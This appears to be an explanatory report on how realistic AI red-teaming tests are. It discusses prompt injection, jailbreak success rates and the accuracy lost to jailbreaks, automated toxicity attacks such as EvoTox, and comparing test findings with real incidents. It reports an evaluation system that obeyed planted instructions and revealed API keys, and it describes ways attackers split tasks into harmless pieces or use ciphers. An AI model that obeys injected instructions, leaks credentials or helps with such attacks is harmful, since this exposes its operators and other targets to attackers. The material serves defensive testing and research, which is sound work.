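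The last row is the hardest to reproduce in a test. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations, and the system revealed its API keys. The attacker then used the keys to continue attacking the vendor and other targets. A follow-on campaign targeted about 30 AI companies with similar techniques in four days. A benchmark such as AgentDojo would record the first step as one successful injection and would not measure what followed, although most of the damage could come from how the attacker uses the keys.

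Allowing unlimited queries makes a test too harsh, while restricting the attacker to a chat window makes it too mild. Nobody knows how large either error is, so they can't be assumed to cancel out. A developer can learn more by changing one condition at a time, for example by running the same attack with and without bans.

### Testing a model as a coding agent

Scale AI recommends testing models the way attackers use them. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) advise testers to run the model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and to have security experts judge whether what it builds is dangerous. In a chat, a tester often has to guess whether the model's code would work, whereas an agent can run the code, read the error message and fix the mistake, which gives the experts a finished program to examine.

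The company's graders give each conversation two scores. They rate how harmful the request is before they read the reply, because a dangerous reply can make an innocent request look suspicious. They also rate how much closer the reply brings the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. Someone who gets working code only has to find a target, while someone who gets an explanation also has to write the code. A working scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target.

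Oathout and colleagues score the whole conversation because attackers split jobs into harmless-looking pieces. This catches, for example, three partial answers that add up to a working tool. It would miss the weapons engineers, who spread the pieces across separate sessions, unless the developer also linked those sessions.

Scale AI's published figures come from a simpler test than the one it recommends. In September 2026, it sent 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse to six models, with no follow-up messages. The leading open-weight model gave a harmful and usable answer to 44% of them, according to a language-model judge. The rate was under 16% for every closed model from a leading company, and under 1% for the best two. The test doesn't measure how these models would behave as agents on long tasks.

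An attacker might switch to a free model when a closed model refuses a request. The refusal prevents very little harm if the free model has similar skill and would answer, but much more if the free model is too weak to do the job. Testers who want to estimate a safeguard's effect therefore have to compare the closed model's help with the best help available elsewhere.

### Whether the inputs sound natural

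Many automated attacks produce text that no ordinary user would write. One remedy is a likelihood term like AST's, and one way to check whether the text seems natural is to ask people to read it. Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) asked people to do this in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, which tests EvoTox, a program that tries to make a model produce toxic replies. EvoTox starts with a question, has a language model write five new versions, and keeps the one whose reply scores highest on Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. It then repeats the process from that version.

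The team asked 81 people, recruited from its own contacts, which of two prompts was easier to read and understand. A score of 1 means everyone found EvoTox's prompt much more fluent, and −1 means the opposite.

| EvoTox's prompts compared with | Average score | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered questions | −0.14 | 0.07 |
| Published jailbreaks | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| AutoDAN, an automated attack | 0.13 | 0.15 |

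An agreement score of 0 is what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. On average, the raters clearly preferred EvoTox's prompts to the published jailbreaks. The other two differences are small, the raters hardly agreed with one another, and each comparison used only ten pairs of prompts.

A second group, 30 psychologists and psychotherapists, rated the model's replies from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Replies to the original questions averaged 1.6, and replies to EvoTox's versions averaged 4.5. Agreement between raters was moderate, at 0.42 and 0.43 in two surveys. This is the more convincing result because it shows that EvoTox had found replies that people also considered toxic, not just ones that Perspective scored too highly. All the raters were Western European, so people elsewhere might judge toxicity differently.

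A fluent prompt isn't necessarily realistic. Corbo and colleagues checked whether a prompt was easy to read, but not whether a real user would send it. Real attackers don't always write naturally. Ciphers appeared in 19 of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected, mostly from people who had attacked deployed safeguards. By contrast, a Russian buyer of military goods sent Claude requests for price quotes and supplier searches that looked entirely routine. Testers should therefore require natural text when they are studying accidents or attackers who need to avoid notice, but not as a general rule.

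### What a successful attack is worth

A jailbroken model may give a wrong answer, but harmful answers are hard to check. Rando and colleagues point out that people without expertise struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (*The Jailbreak Tax*, 2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told some models not to answer questions on maths or biology, and trained others to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to involve bombs or drugs so that it would refuse them. They used a version about unicorns and potions to check that the rewording itself hadn't made the problems harder.

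They then jailbroke the models and calculated

$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{B-J}{B},$$

where $B$ is the original model's accuracy and $J$ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. Llama 3.1 70B normally gets 93.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems right. The PAIR attack cut its accuracy by 91%, which leaves about 8% of its answers correct. The largest loss in the study was 92%. Some other attacks, such as filling the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions, cost almost nothing. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the loss was at most 26%.

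Zhu and colleagues found much smaller losses on newer models. They applied their 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

The two studies' results differ partly because 92% is the worst case and 7.7% is an average. The type of question also matters, because a model that normally scores 80% on four-option questions can still get 25% by guessing, so it can hardly lose more than 69% of its score. On open maths problems, it can lose nearly all of its score.

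The studies also used different kinds of attack. In Nikolić and colleagues' study, the attacks that reduced performance most have a language model rewrite the prompt, which can distort or bury the question. Zhu and colleagues used only attacks that put the question into a fixed template or cipher, and a model that can decode the cipher gets the original question back. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, but a larger model can't recover information that a rewrite has removed. This probably explains why stronger models lost less performance in Zhu and colleagues' study, while Nikolić and colleagues found no such benefit when they compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

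Although the average loss is low, some jailbreaks do much more damage to a model's abilities. Two of the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers described earlier made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science. But an attacker can choose the jailbreak that does the least damage. BPJ reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%, perhaps because the model can ignore the prefix and read the question as usual. Most of the other jailbreaks don't get past current classifiers, so their average loss matters less than BPJ's. Zhu and colleagues rightly conclude that developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

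Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on long tasks, where an early mistake can spoil every later step. In a preliminary test on an agent task, some of the same jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without its usual refusals by 40% on average. However, Nikolić and colleagues cite an earlier study of agents that found little loss of performance, though it tested only one jailbreak.

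Testers can combine a jailbreak's success rate with the loss in accuracy it causes. Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right. One jailbreak gets answers to 90 of the questions but reduces the model's accuracy by 90%, so about 7 answers are correct. Another gets answers to only 30 but reduces accuracy by 2%, so about 24 are correct. The second has a much lower attack success rate but is more useful to an attacker, who also has far fewer wrong answers to sort through.

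Even a correct answer may not lead to harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites, and most drew little response from real readers. A judge that scored the articles would have counted thousands of successes. A success rate can also understate harm. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban didn't affect the system because it runs on local models.

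### Checking a test against later incidents

A developer can check how realistic a test was by comparing its findings with what attackers do after release. Before release, the testers record each way they found to break the system, along with the attacker's time, access and tools. They also list the conditions they didn't reproduce. After release, the developer collects incidents for a fixed period from its own monitoring, bounty reports and public posts. It then tries the attack from each incident on the version the testers used, since a later update may have introduced the weakness.

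Suppose testers find nine ways to hijack an email assistant, and over the next six months the company confirms 20 hijackings, all of which also work on the tested version. Eleven used a method the testers had found, so the test covered 55% of the incidents. Another six began with a stolen customer account, and three built up over a week of emails. A larger attack budget would probably not have helped the testers find these, because they had no stolen accounts and stopped after a day. The next test should include stolen accounts and week-long attacks.

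If attackers used only four of the nine tested methods, the other five may still be realistic. The developer may have fixed those weaknesses, attackers may have found something easier, or monitoring may have missed the attacks. For example, Anthropic began investigating a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic only after an outside group tipped it off. Attacks split into innocent-looking pieces are especially easy to miss, so a developer that relies on its own monitoring will tend to overestimate how complete its tests were.

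The developer should publish the untested conditions next to the success rate. For the email assistant, it might write: "Ten testers who knew how the filter worked each spent eight hours attacking the assistant. They did not use stolen accounts, combine the assistant with other models, or continue an attack for more than one day." A customer whose staff often lose their passwords would know that the test left out one of their main risks.
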